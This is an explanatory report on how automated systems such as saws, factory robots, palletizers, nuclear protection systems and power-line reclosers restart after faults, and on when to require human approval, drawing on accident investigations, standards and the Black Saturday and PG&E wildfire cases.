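# Automatic recovery in automated control systems and the role of human review

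## What self-restoration is and when a person's decision is worth waiting for

Self-restoration is when an automated function that has lost control of something regains control without a person restoring it. Such functions run in power networks, aircraft, spacecraft and cloud computing services, where most interruptions are short and a person may be slow to arrive or out of reach. The risk is that a function resumes while the original problem remains, or while someone is relying on it to stay off.

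If the power fails during a cut, someone using a circular saw may put it down with its switch still on and go to check the fuse box. When the power returns, a saw without restart protection starts spinning with nobody holding it. Bosch's *Restart protection*, a page from a power-tool manual, describes the usual remedy, which is to keep the motor off until the user moves the switch to off and then on again. A US workplace rule, quoted in the US Forest Service's *Woodworking Machinery Requirements*, requires protection against automatic restart on woodworking machines wherever a restart might injure the operator. The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA (2005), confirmed in a letter that the rule applies at any supply voltage, though most metalworking tools face no equally explicit rule. A refrigerator on the same household circuit has no such protection and should restart on its own, because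 food could spoil if it stayed off until someone switched it back on.

### Terms

*Control authority* is the power to act on the controlled thing, or to direct the person who acts on it. A function that moves nothing itself can therefore have control authority, such as a cockpit display that shows a pilot where to steer. *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) defines authority as a relation between two parties, in which one has authority over a resource if it can control that resource to the other's detriment. The paper distinguishes three levels of authority. A party with access can use the resource, a party with pre-emptability can take it from the other whenever it needs to, and a party with a control guarantee cannot have it taken back. If a human and a machine both have pre-emptability, they can keep taking control from each other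 indefinitely.

In *self-restoration*, an automated function regains control authority it had lost, without a human restoring it. *Automatic recovery* is the broader category of any return to service after a fault without human action. A spare server taking over from a broken one is automatic recovery but not self-restoration, because no function has regained authority it had lost.

A *transient fault* disappears by itself or after a brief interruption, while a *persistent fault* is still present when the system tries to resume. A *safe state* is a condition in which the system can wait without causing harm. A stopped saw is in a safe state, but an aircraft in flight can't simply stop and wait.

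A *latch* is logic that keeps a system stopped after the triggering condition has gone, until someone deliberately releases it. Releasing the latch is called a *reset*, which permits a restart but does not necessarily cause one. For its workshops, the physics laboratory SLAC recommends a device between socket and machine that trips when the power fails and blocks any restart until someone resets it by hand. Designers who allow automatic recovery attempts can limit them with a *dwell time*, which is how long conditions must stay normal before control may return, and with *lockout*, a state in which the system makes no more automatic attempts after a set number have failed.

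*Human review* means that a person examines a restoration before it happens (approval) or afterward (audit) and can refuse or reverse it. The term does not cover people who can only watch.

### What prompts a return

Systems most often restore themselves because a fault seems to have cleared. Power lines that switch themselves back on work this way, as did the flight guidance that reappeared on Air France 447 without the crew asking for it. A system can judge whether a fault has cleared only from its sensors and its programmed picture of the situation, so it may be wrong. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024) describes the resulting hazard as literal-minded automation, in which the system's action fits its model of the world but not the actual world.

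A function may also restore itself when a human override ends, such as when a driver lifts a foot from the brake or a pilot releases a switch, as happened on the Boeing 737 MAX. In this case the uncertainty is about what the person wanted, because letting go can mean "carry on" or that the person thinks the matter is settled. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, a review of the aviation research, Olson (2001) notes that machines generally cannot sense an operator's goals, so designers have to build in assumptions about them, some of which turn out to be wrong.

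The remaining trigger is the lifting or bypassing of a stop that someone in authority imposed, for example on an AI agent working on a company's servers. There may be no fault, and every sensor may read normal throughout. The question to settle is whether anyone released the stop and, if so, whether they had the authority to do it.

### Awareness and intent

Designs differ in how much awareness and intent they require of a person, and the two are easily confused. *Awareness* means the person knows that control was lost or has returned, and in what mode. *Intent* means the person deliberately acts to restore control.

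| Form of return | What the person does | Awareness | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent return | Nothing | Not provided for | Not required |
| Announced return | Nothing, unless to object | Offered, not confirmed | Not required |
| Return after acknowledgement | Confirms having seen the notice | Confirmed, at least formally | Not required |
| Return only on deliberate command | Acts to restore control | Presumed | Required |

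In practice, a person can miss an announced return and be as uninformed as if it had been silent. *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation* (Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, 2014) separates "hidden" mode changes, which the machine does not indicate, from "unseen" ones, which it indicates but the pilot misses. The study put ten general aviation pilots in a simulator whose autopilot could change mode by itself, and staged three conflicts. Eight pilots never noticed the first conflict, which led to a potential collision with another aircraft. All ten noticed the third, but only one claimed to have understood what the autopilot was doing.

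When a system announces its return beforehand and proceeds unless someone objects, the person also becomes a manager of exceptions. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods studied this role in proposals for air traffic control. A person who objects early has little evidence to go on, but waiting for more leaves little time to act.

Acknowledgement forces some response, but pressing "OK" may not show that the person understood the message. A command is stronger evidence of awareness and intent, provided it was deliberate. Olson recounts the crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya in 1994, where the copilot accidentally engaged the go-around mode, which climbs away from the runway. The autopilot trimmed the nose up while the crew, unaware of the mode, pushed it down to land. The aircraft stalled and 264 people died. Bosch's off-then-on sequence offers some protection against accidental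 commands, because few people do both steps by accident.

### A simple decision model

Whether to wait for a person can be partly calculated. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a criterion based on expected value. It uses the rates at which the human and the automation each miss failures and raise false alarms, the losses from wrong decisions and gains from right ones, and the prior probability of failure. The model below is a cruder illustration made for this report, and its figures don't describe any real system.

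Suppose that a function has stopped and its checks now show the fault gone. Let

- *q* be the chance that the fault persists all the same;
- *H* be the harm of restoring control into it;
- *D* be the cost of waiting for a person, including good restorations that the person wrongly refuses;
- *r* be the share of bad restorations that the person catches.

If the function returns by itself, the expected cost is *qH*. If a person must approve first (call this a human gate), the wait costs *D*, and the bad restorations that slip past the person still cost *q*(1 − *r*)*H*. The gate therefore costs *D* + *q*(1 − *r*)*H*. Subtracting one from the other, the gate pays when

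*rqH* > *D*.

The left-hand side is the harm that the person actually prevents, averaged over all restorations, good and bad.

If *q* = 0.02 and *H* = 1,000,000, in dollars or any other unit, automatic return costs 20,000 on average. With a reviewer who catches half the bad restorations (*r* = 0.5), the gate is worth up to 10,000 in delay. For the same machine and hazard, it is worth only 1,000 with a reviewer who catches a twentieth of them (*r* = 0.05). Wrongful refusals also matter, because 98 of every 100 requests are sound. A reviewer who turns down 5% of the sound requests, at a cost of 10,000 each, adds 490 to *D*, nearly half of what the weaker reviewer saves.

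The formula handles the saw and the refrigerator without precise numbers. For the saw, *H* is the loss of a hand and *D* is having to flick the switch. For the refrigerator, *H* is close to nothing and *D* is the loss of the food.

In larger systems, *D* depends mostly on whether a safe state exists and how long it lasts. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial process control, gives rules of thumb that apply here. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, it should be automatic. Where the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, manual shutdown is workable. Where failure takes seconds, a reliable automatic response is necessary. If nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. *H* grows with control authority. Woods (2025) warned in a seminar talk on AI agents that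 more capable software does more damage when it misbehaves.

The inequality leaves out an alternative to the gate, which is to make the machine more careful. If a longer dwell time cuts *q* from 0.02 to 0.01, it saves 10,000 per restoration, as much as the reviewer who catches half of the bad requests, and it may cost less. But if better automatic checks cut *q* to 0.002, the reviewer would see one bad request in 500 instead of one in 50, and *r* would probably fall.

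*r* is higher when the person has information that the machine lacks. After an earthquake, a power company's instruments can show that a line is sound, but not that a towel has fallen on an electric heater. Inagi City's *Be careful of electrical fires!*, advice from a municipality in Tokyo, tells residents to look for water damage, damaged wiring and flammable material before they switch the power back on. These checks may catch a good deal, but only if the resident is there to make them. EC&M's *More Seismometric Circuit Breakers Needed in Japan to Avoid Fires* reports that after the 1995 Great Hanshin Earthquake, returning power started fires through appliances that people had left on when they evacuated. For empty houses, Inagi City's *Seismic Breaker* recommends a device that cuts the supply when it detects strong shaking. This device is a latch in the terms above, because it keeps the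 house in a safe state until someone is there to check it.

### Why people miss bad restorations

Bainbridge's paper mostly gives reasons to doubt the high *r* that designers tend to assume when they add a human gate. It deals with operators who watch an automatic plant and take over when something goes wrong. Her central irony is that automation removes the practice operators need to take over successfully.

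Attention is the best-known limit. Even a highly motivated person can watch a source for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. This is a serious weakness for announced return, which depends on someone watching, but less so for a gate, which alerts the person when there is something to decide.

Her other points apply fully to a gate. She reports that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A reviewer called in by an alert has not had that time and must decide with minimal information. Manual skill fades without use, and so does knowledge of the plant, because people recall best what they recall often. She feared that the automated plants of her day depended on the experience of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Asking for a written record does not help much, because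 people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

In her hardest argument, Bainbridge asks on what basis a person can overrule the computer if human judgement was not good enough to make the decision. The company installed the computer because it weighs more variables than a person can, faster and by more exact criteria, so the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. She calls this task impossible. That seems too strong for the resident with the towel and the heater, who knows something the power company does not, but it is about right for a reviewer whose only evidence is the sensor reading the machine has already accepted.

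Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, describe automation surprises in aviation, in which the crew's idea of what the automation is doing no longer matches what it is doing. One cause is mode error, an action that would be right in one mode of a device but is wrong in its current mode. In Olson's example, an Airbus A320 crew approaching Strasbourg in 1992 meant to set a gentle glide path of about three degrees, but in the active mode their entry commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft hit the ground miles short of the runway. Woods and Sarter found the potential for surprise greatest when three things coincide: the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user's understanding of it has gaps, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Self-restoration meets the first condition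 by definition, and restoring itself silently nearly guarantees that a system meets the third.

In Woods and Sarter's research, crews usually discovered the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour, for instance when it flew through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, and seldom from the displays. By then they may have had little time to recover. Woods and Sarter also observe that monitoring and communicating take more work as trouble in the underlying process grows. A request to restore control almost always comes just after something has gone wrong, so it reaches the reviewer when the workload is higher and time may be short.

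Some reviewers see contrary evidence and approve anyway. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes people who follow an automated cue without checking easily available evidence from people who know of that evidence and still follow the cue. A clearer display should help the first group but can do little for the second, who have already read the evidence.

*Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020), a driving-simulator study, suggests how the method of transferring control affects collisions. In each run, 11 people steered round ten obstacles, two of them invisible to the driver and another two undetected by the automation. Drivers had about four seconds to respond once an obstacle came into view. When the automation missed an obstacle, teams did worst if the driver had to notice and press a button to take over. They did worst with obstacles the driver could not see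 when the automation took over the steering. Sharing control reduced collisions with the hidden obstacles overall, but it also caused occasional collisions with obstacles that both the driver and the automation could see, which should be counted in *D*.

### When the person and the machine disagree

Tessier and Dehais, of the French aerospace institutes Onera and ISAE, report an experiment that is almost exactly a case of self-restoration. A ground robot searched for targets by itself, and when it found one, a remote operator took over the steering to identify it. While the operator was steering, the experimenter triggered a battery failure. A safety procedure then took back control of navigation and drove the robot towards base.

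The screen showed this in three places. The battery icon went from green to orange, the mode label blinked twice as it changed from "manual" to "supervised", and a display read "Back to base". Nine of the 13 participants understood none of these signals. Eye tracking showed that they hadn't looked at any of the three areas because they were watching the camera picture of the target. They kept steering towards the target while the robot was attempting to return to base. Psychologists call this narrowed focus attentional tunnelling. Adding more alarms is a poor remedy, because the person is already missing the ones on the screen.

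In a second experiment, with 11 participants, the researchers replaced the camera picture for four seconds with a message that the battery had failed and the robot was returning to base. Nine participants gave up control at once. The other two said they had understood but thought they had time to finish before the battery ran out.

These groups are small, and the robot was right to go home every time. The result is good evidence about how to make a person aware of a return, but it does not measure *r*, because a participant who would yield to any confident message would have done perfectly well. Only the two who kept steering showed that they had weighed the robot's decision against what they knew.

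## Factory machines: why clearing a stop must not start the machine

When a jam or an open guard stops a factory machine, someone usually has to reach inside to fix it, and may still be inside when the fault clears. Designers therefore require a person to reset the machine and then give a separate start command. Most stopped machines are in a safe state, so waiting for both steps loses some production but does little other harm.

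### From open guard to restart

Take a welding robot in a fenced cell with one gate, which a worker opens to pick up a dropped part.

| Step | What happens | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The gate opens | A switch on the gate sends a stop command | Someone reaching moving parts |
| The stop latches | The controller holds the stop, whatever the gate does next | A restart because the gate swings or its switch flickers |
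| The gate closes | Nothing moves, but a reset becomes possible | The gate acting as a start button |
| A person resets | Someone outside checks the whole cell, then presses the reset button | Release of the latch with a worker inside |
| A person starts the robot | A second command sets it moving | The reset itself causing motion |

The latch matters most to a worker who is still inside when the gate closes. A colleague may push the gate shut in passing, and if that restarted the robot, the worker would have no warning. The latch keeps the robot stopped until somebody presses reset, and that person should be standing where they can see the worker. The separate start command covers a smaller risk, that someone presses reset only to clear an alarm and does not expect anything to move.

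ISO 13849-1, the international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, turns most of this into requirements. Where the risk assessment calls for a manual reset, the reset must have its own hand-operated device and require a deliberate action. It must not cause motion, only make the controller ready to accept a separate start command. PLCnext's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards*, a help page for users of safety controllers, adds that all the protective equipment must be working first. It also says that the controller must respond to a "falling edge", the moment the person releases the button, so a button that is jammed or taped down can't trigger a reset.

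That is the reset clause from before the standard's fourth edition. *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), explains that designers must now define each safety function in detail at the start of development.

Two other standards deal with unintended starts. ISO 14118 (ISO, 2017) separates measures that prevent accidental start commands from measures that keep a stop command in force. IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, says that a machine must not restart by itself when power returns if the restart could be dangerous.

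### When clearing the fault is the start signal

*Worker Killed when Caught Inside a Palletizer Hoist Area* (2007), a report by NIOSH, the US institute for workplace safety research, reconstructs a 2004 death at a Massachusetts ice cream plant. The palletizer stacked cartons on pallets. Its hoist lifted each empty pallet once electronic eyes had confirmed the pallet's position. A light curtain, which stops the machine when something interrupts its infrared beams, guarded the exit, but it was switched off from the time a full pallet left until the next empty one was in place.

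At about 1:30 a.m. an empty pallet came in and the eyes failed to detect it, as sometimes happened with broken or crooked pallets, so the hoist stayed down. Nobody saw what happened next, but the operator, who was working overtime after a full shift, apparently walked through the inactive light curtain and straightened the pallet. The machine then detected the pallet and raised the hoist with him on top, crushing him against the plate above. A co-worker reached an emergency stop too late.

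The sensor correctly detected that the pallet was in place. In the decision model above, *q* is the chance that the fault persists, and here the fault had gone. For machinery, *q* has to mean the chance that resuming is unsafe for any reason, and one likely reason is that the person who cleared the fault is still there. There was also no latch to release. The controller was waiting for a pallet, so the operator gave the start signal himself when he moved the pallet.

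Similar machines had caused similar accidents before. OSHA's *Employee injured when palletizer actuates unexpectedly* describes a worker at a sugar company in 1987 who started the machine by shifting a misaligned bag, which had apparently been blocking a light beam. In Minnesota in 1996, a man was clearing a photoelectric cell on a soft-drink palletizer when, according to OSHA's *Employee killed when crushed by pallet lift*, the computer tried to reset its cycle and the lift came down on him. Opening the machine's gate would have shut it down, but NIOSH's *Worker Dies After Being Crushed By A Soft Drink Palletizer Lift* (1996) notes that workers could also get in by removing two safety chains, and OSHA found that the opening he used had no interlock.

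### What European law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. Its general rule is that a machine may start, or restart after a stoppage for any reason, only when someone deliberately operates a control. Releasing an emergency stop may "only permit restarting", not trigger it. The machine must not start unexpectedly when its power supply or network connection returns.

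The Regulation also requires that the operator be able to make sure from each control position that nobody is in the danger zone, or else that the control system prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning before it starts, and people must have time to leave or to prevent the start. The warning is rightly a last resort, since it fails if the person inside doesn't notice it. The announced returns described earlier have the same weakness.

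Extra rules apply to machinery with "self-evolving behaviour", such as machines that use machine learning, when it operates with some autonomy. It must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The control system must also prevent the machine or an operator from changing settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. If a machine learned that operators nearly always approve a restart, it could not lawfully skip the approval where doing so put someone at risk.

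Software-based safety systems in these machines must allow data on their safety decisions to be recorded and kept for a year. The data serve only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so the provision does not help a plant's own workers find out why a machine restarted.

In July 2026 the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which requires the Commission to add rules for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that machinery has left the directly applicable rules of the EU's AI Act before replacements exist. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational risks, says the aim is to reorganise manufacturers' obligations, not to remove them. The objection has some force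 for AI-specific duties such as data governance, but less for restarts, because the Machinery Regulation's general rule covers machines with or without AI.

### Machines that may restart themselves

The European Union makes a large exception to this rule for machines in automatic mode, which may restart after a stoppage without anyone intervening, provided that this does not lead to a hazardous situation. Many production lines could hardly work without the exception, because machines routinely pause for the next part. Its safety depends on whether people can get in during a pause. The ice cream palletizer was also in automatic mode, and people at that plant routinely got in during pauses.

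An engineer often makes this choice when configuring the controls. Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards* describes a software block that can prevent a restart when the controller starts up or when someone releases the emergency stop. The company leaves the user to plan the restart behaviour from a risk analysis, and warns that the machine may need an additional start command after a reset.

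Motor drives, which control the speed of electric motors, can go further and reset their own faults. A typical drive can restart itself after overcurrent, overvoltage, undervoltage and external faults. The manufacturer may leave this function off by default and tell users to make sure that no dangerous situation can occur before they turn it on. The person who turns it on is then approving all later automatic restarts in advance. That can be reasonable for a fan in a locked duct, where conditions change little, but it is a poor arrangement for a conveyor that people have to unjam by hand.

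Another approach is to limit the number of automatic restart attempts, as power companies do on lines that switch back on automatically. CPI's *Installation and Operation Manual* for a radio transmitter describes a unit that turns off its high voltage when it detects a fault and, for most faults, then returns to its previous state. If three faults occur within 20 seconds, the high voltage stays off until the unit receives a reset command. A persistent fault, such as an interlock stuck open, reaches this limit because the unit detects it again on each attempt.

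An intermittent fault may not trigger the lockout. If one recurred every 11 seconds, any three in a row would span 22 seconds, so under the rule as written the transmitter could keep recycling without ever latching. Counting faults over a longer period would catch this, but would also cause more lockouts from unrelated transient faults. The manual says that people should investigate every fault, and warns that a reset without corrective action can cause damage. The lockout is therefore useful only if someone looks for the cause before pressing the reset button.

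### Nuclear protection systems

Nuclear plants also separate the end of an alarm from the return to normal, though for a somewhat different reason. IEEE 603, a standard for nuclear power station safety systems, requires a protective action to run to completion once it has begun. An operator must then act deliberately to return the system to normal. A draft rule from the US nuclear regulator, NRC (1997), applied the standard's 1991 edition to future changes to protection systems in operating plants.

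When high pressure triggers a reactor shutdown, the first few seconds of the shutdown may bring the pressure back below the limit. A system that followed only its current sensor readings might then stop the shutdown halfway, even though the reactor still needed to shut down and the pressure had fallen only because the shutdown was working.

A factory latch mostly has to keep a machine stopped, while a nuclear protection system has to complete a whole sequence of actions, but the same mistake is possible in a factory. A motor that trips from overheating cools down while it is off, so a normal temperature is then weak evidence that the cause has gone.

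### Nuisance stops and defeated guards

These safeguards work only if people use them, and frequent stops give people a reason not to. Suppose that clearing a misread pallet takes 60 seconds with the proper procedure and 10 seconds without it. At 40 stops a shift, the procedure adds 33 minutes. The worker has probably also found the cell empty every time so far, so looking before pressing reset starts to seem pointless, much as people may come to approve an AI agent's requests out of habit. In the model's terms, *D* adds up over the shift while *r* falls.

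At Ajin USA, a car-parts plant in Alabama, workers regularly entered robot cells to wipe welding dust off sensors. Opening the gate disabled the robots, and the written procedure required each person going in to hang a personal lock on it. The locks would keep the gate open, and the robots off, until everyone had removed theirs. In June 2016 a 20-year-old machine operator entered a cell to deal with a sensor fault while two supervisors and other employees were inside. None of them had hung a lock. A robot started up and pinned her against another machine, and she died the next day.

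*Joon, LLC d/b/a Ajin USA*, a decision from OSHRC, the US commission that hears workplace safety disputes, sets out what the company admitted in a plea agreement. Video of the 15 minutes before the accident showed operators entering cells without following the lock procedure five other times, each time with a supervisor present. Managers had received emails in 2014, 2015 and 2016 warning that employees were not following the procedure. The company also admitted that the robot could not have started if employees had followed it.

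The best figures on how often people defeat safeguards come from Germany. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a survey of 839 people, mostly safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that people defeated safeguards on 27.2% of the machines in their companies: 17.2% temporarily, for certain tasks, and 10% permanently. Troubleshooting and fault clearance was the task most often named as leading to this, by 63.3% of respondents. Guards are therefore often out of action during fault clearance, when an unexpected restart is most likely to hurt someone.

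These figures are respondents' estimates, not inspection results. DGUV recruited respondents through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media, which may have attracted people already worried about the problem. The trend is also unclear. An earlier German study, also published by DGUV, put the share of affected machines at 37% or more, and 57.3% of the newer respondents thought that defeating had become less common over ten years. But the newer estimate for wood and metal companies is 39.6%.

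The harm is harder to measure. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) attributes about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany to defeated safeguards and cites the same survey, but none of the survey's 16 questions was about the number of injuries. In the survey, 25.7% of respondents said an accident of this kind had happened in their companies. The survey also didn't measure how often people reset a machine without looking, which would be difficult because a careless press of the button leaves the same record as a careful one.

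Stricter discipline might help. Where superiors tolerated defeating safeguards, respondents estimated that it affected 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, although companies with awkward machines may also be more likely to tolerate it. But KANBrief (2012), a German newsletter on safety standards, reports that many machines have no safe mode for troubleshooting, so workers cannot troubleshoot them without defeating the safeguards. Even where a safe mode exists, it may block the worker's view or slow the job down.

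The ice cream company responded to its operator's death by planning a second light curtain, so that one would always be on. It also made a pole for straightening pallets without entering the machine. NIOSH's first recommendation was to inspect the pallets and the mechanism that feeds them, so that the machine stops less often.

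## Power lines that switch themselves back on

A stopped factory machine can usually stay off until someone inspects it. When an overhead power line trips, its customers have no power until it comes back on, and the nearest crew may be a long drive away. Most of the faults that trip these lines also disappear within seconds, because a branch falls clear or the effects of a lightning strike die away. Utilities therefore install *reclosers*, circuit breakers that switch a line back on automatically. On most days this shortens outages, but in hot, dry and windy weather it can start a fire.

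### How a recloser works

Suppose that the wind blows a branch across two wires. Current surges through the branch and then through the air around it, as an electric arc. The recloser responds in five steps:

1. It detects the surge and opens, which cuts off the power.
2. It stays open for a set "dead time", often a few seconds. With no current to feed it, the arc dies and the air becomes an insulator again. The branch may also fall.
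3. It closes. If the current is now normal it stays closed, and customers have seen their lights blink.
4. If the fault current returns, it opens again and repeats the cycle.
5. After a set number of failed attempts, commonly three, it locks out, and the line stays dead until a person restores it.

Many reclosers open quickly on the first attempts and more slowly on later ones. The slower setting leaves the fault live longer so that a nearby fuse has time to blow and disconnect only the damaged part of the network. Fewer customers then lose power and the crew knows where to look, but the fault releases more energy.

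The Victorian Bushfires Royal Commission's *Electricity-caused fire* (2010), a chapter from the public inquiry into the 2009 fires in Victoria, Australia, reports that 70 to 75% of faults over a year are transient. Engineers often quote 80% or more for overhead lines. A transient fault interrupts supply for a few seconds on a line with a recloser, but without one it can cause an outage of one to three hours while a crew drives out, replaces a fuse and patrols the line.

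### Why reclosers give up

The case for lockout is easiest to see with made-up figures. Suppose 85 of every 100 faults are transient and 15 are persistent, and each attempt clears 90% of the remaining transient faults.

The first attempt clears 76.5 of the original 100 faults. That leaves 8.5 transient faults and all 15 persistent ones, so after one failed attempt the chance that a fault is transient drops from 85% to 36%. The second attempt leaves 0.85 transient faults among 15.85, or about 5%. A third attempt would restore power after fewer than one of the original faults and would send current back into the 15 persistent ones.

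In the decision model, *q* rises from 15% to 64% and then to 95% because the attempts fail, even though nothing on the line has changed. A simple recloser has little other evidence, since it measures current and can't detect whether a wire is lying in the grass. The illustration probably overstates the chance that later attempts succeed, because a branch that stayed put through the first one may be wedged.

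### Black Saturday

On 7 February 2009, which Australians call Black Saturday, failed electrical equipment started five of Victoria's 11 major fires. The Kilmore East fire killed 119 people. It began when a wire, probably 43 years old, broke on a single-wire line. These lines supply remote properties cheaply by using the ground in place of a return wire. The recloser put power back into the broken line three times. The arc threw out plasma at 5,000°C at the initial fault and each time the power returned.

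The line served 20 customers, and the arcing on it lasted 3.6 seconds in total. With reclosing switched off, the arcing would have lasted 0.2 seconds, and according to expert evidence before the Royal Commission, the fire probably would not have started.

The line's owner, SP AusNet, generally set this type of recloser to open quickly twice and then slowly twice. If this one followed the pattern, and each quick opening took 0.2 seconds, the last two attempts, which were the least likely to work, account for 3.2 of the 3.6 seconds. A longer arc can dry out the vegetation around it and heat it until it ignites. The experts considered the duration of a fault the most important factor in whether it starts a fire.

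Reclosing was also less useful in the weather that made it dangerous. On SP AusNet's three-phase network, only 85 of that day's 264 outages (32%) came from transient faults, against a long-term average of over 70%. The table repeats the illustration above with the 32% share and the same assumption that each attempt clears 90% of transient faults.

| Chance that the fault is transient | Ordinary day (assumed 85%) | Black Saturday (32%) |
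|---|---|---|
| Before any attempt | 85% | 32% |
| After one failed attempt | 36% | 4% |
| After two failed attempts | 5% | 0.5% |

On Black Saturday, one failed attempt was about as strong a sign of a persistent fault as two would be on the assumed ordinary day. The pattern was similar but milder in records from Powercor, the state's other large rural distributor. Over five years, 70% of recloses succeeded on ordinary days, compared with 53% on total fire ban days, when the authorities forbid open fires. There were 1.89 failed recloses a day on fire ban days, up from 1.26 on ordinary days, even though the breakers operated slightly less often.

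Switching off reclosing would not have prevented every fire. Two others that day, at Coleraine and Horsham, began on single-wire lines without reclosers. At Coleraine the wire came to rest against a tree, which let through too little extra current to blow the fuse, so the line's protection did not limit the fault.

### Who should decide, and what Victoria changed

Both distributors had known about the danger for decades and already switched off reclosing on some lines on total fire ban days. Powercor chose the lines from an old table of fault energy and fire risk, but could no longer find the analysis behind it. According to the table, faults on single-wire lines released too little energy to matter. An SP AusNet document warned that if reclosing was left on and a persistent fault started a fire, "defence of the situation would be difficult". Paul Adams, a former SP AusNet manager, told the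 Royal Commission that switching off reclosing was an easy decision for fire prevention, but that thinking about customers led to the opposite decision.

The inquiry concluded that distributors should not make this decision alone, partly because regulators rewarded them for reliable supply. The main argument for keeping reclosers on was that people need electricity during a fire for things such as water pumps and communications. The inquiry replied that single-wire lines can't carry enough power to supply towns, so hospitals and pumping stations are unlikely to depend on them. People who can't do without power need a backup anyway, because a persistent fault will cut them off whatever the recloser does. This seems right, though it is less reassuring for someone in a farmhouse with an electric pump and no generator. The inquiry wanted distributors to warn such customers so that their fire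 plans would not rely on mains power.

It recommended two rules:

- On single-wire lines, distributors should disable reclosing for the six most dangerous weeks of every fire season.
- On 22,000-volt lines, they should allow only one attempt on total fire ban days.

The rules differ mostly because of the equipment. The single-wire lines had more than 1,000 mechanical reclosers that could only be changed on site, and nobody could visit them all every time the forecast turned bad. Operators could adjust most of the other reclosers remotely. A single reclosing attempt would still clear most transient faults, and would at least halve the energy that a persistent fault released.

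Victoria then replaced much of the equipment. The Victorian Government's *Powerline Bushfire Safety Program* lists more than 1,700 new reclosers on 30,000 km of single-wire lines. On total fire ban days and "code red" days, the most dangerous, these are allowed only one shut-off before they disconnect the power, according to the World Energy Council's *Victorian Bushfires* (2019). They can therefore work normally for the rest of the summer, including most of the six weeks when the inquiry would have kept reclosers out of use.

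For the 22,000-volt lines, the state turned to rapid earth fault current limiters, which act when a wire touches the ground or a tree. Energy Safe Victoria's *Rapid Earth Fault Current Limiter (REFCL) reports* trace the idea to the Powerline Bushfire Safety Taskforce's *Final Report* (2011), which followed the inquiry. The Victorian Government planned limiters at 45 substations and expected them to make fires from these lines up to 70% less likely in some cases. Victorian minister Lily D'Ambrosio said the limiters operated 33 times on total fire ban days in the summer of 2019–20, for faults that could have started catastrophic fires. Nobody knows how many of these faults would have started fires.

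### California's fire-season settings

The Californian utility PG&E goes further when fire risk is high. Under its Enhanced Powerline Safety Settings, which it piloted in 2021, a line trips within about a tenth of a second of a fault and normally stays off until a crew has patrolled it. PG&E explained in 2022 that, unlike its planned shutoffs before severe weather, the settings leave the power on unless a fault occurs. They now cover about 46,000 miles of line and 2 million customers, and PG&E decides once a day where to activate them.

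PG&E's *Annual Implementation Report for 2025 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* (2026) counts 57 reportable ignitions in high fire-threat districts in 2025, the fewest since its records began in 2015. On protected lines in dangerous weather, the ignition rate was 69% lower than before PG&E introduced the settings. Filsinger Energy Partners, the monitor that supports the state regulator's oversight, gives 69% in the main text of its *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026) but 65% in the summary. The 65% figure matches the one PG&E (2025) published for 2024, measured against the 2018–2020 average.

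Both figures suggest a large benefit, but each compares one period with another, and PG&E was also burying lines, insulating wires and cutting trees. The figures also don't separate the effect of faster tripping, which shortens the first arc, from that of the patrol rule, which prevents later ones.

The effect on customers' time without power is just as hard to isolate. An outage on the protected lines lasted 137 minutes for the average affected customer in 2025. Excluding days of major disruption, the average time without power for customers across PG&E's whole network rose from 96 minutes in 2015 to 276 in 2024. It fell to 224 in 2025, helped by milder weather, but PG&E was still in the worst quarter of US utilities. Filsinger Energy Partners attributes the rise to the safety settings, the planned shutoffs and a shift of spending from reliability to fire prevention.

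As part of the programme, PG&E also uses sensors that detect the electrical signature of a wire arcing on the ground. In 2025 they caused 217 outages, 45 of which PG&E judged had probably prevented an ignition. The other 172, nearly four in five, left people without power for no identified benefit. Whether that is too many depends on how bad the 45 fires would have been, and most ignitions stay small.

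Outages can also endanger people. Filsinger Energy Partners treat reliability as a safety matter because some customers depend on medical equipment, air conditioning in extreme heat or electric well pumps. In November 2024 California's wildfire safety regulator, the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, approved PG&E's plan but told the company to better evaluate how the settings affect safety (*Energy Safety Approves 2025 Wildfire Mitigation Plan Update*, 2024). The demand is fair, because if PG&E counts the fires it prevents but treats the outages only as an inconvenience, it will set *D* too low and keep the power off too readily. In 2025 the company supplied more than 2,100 portable and 1,600 permanent batteries to customers at risk from its outages.

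### When the patrol misses the fault

Under the Californian rule, a person decides when to restore power instead of the recloser, and has better evidence than the recloser had. This still fails sometimes. Filsinger Energy Partners reviewed 39 of PG&E's investigations into ignitions between March and September 2025. In five of them, the suspected cause was that someone had restored power to a line that still had a fault after contact with vegetation. PG&E's own review of the year's ignitions found three cases in which the patrol after an outage had not worked as expected and power was restored to a line that still had a fault.

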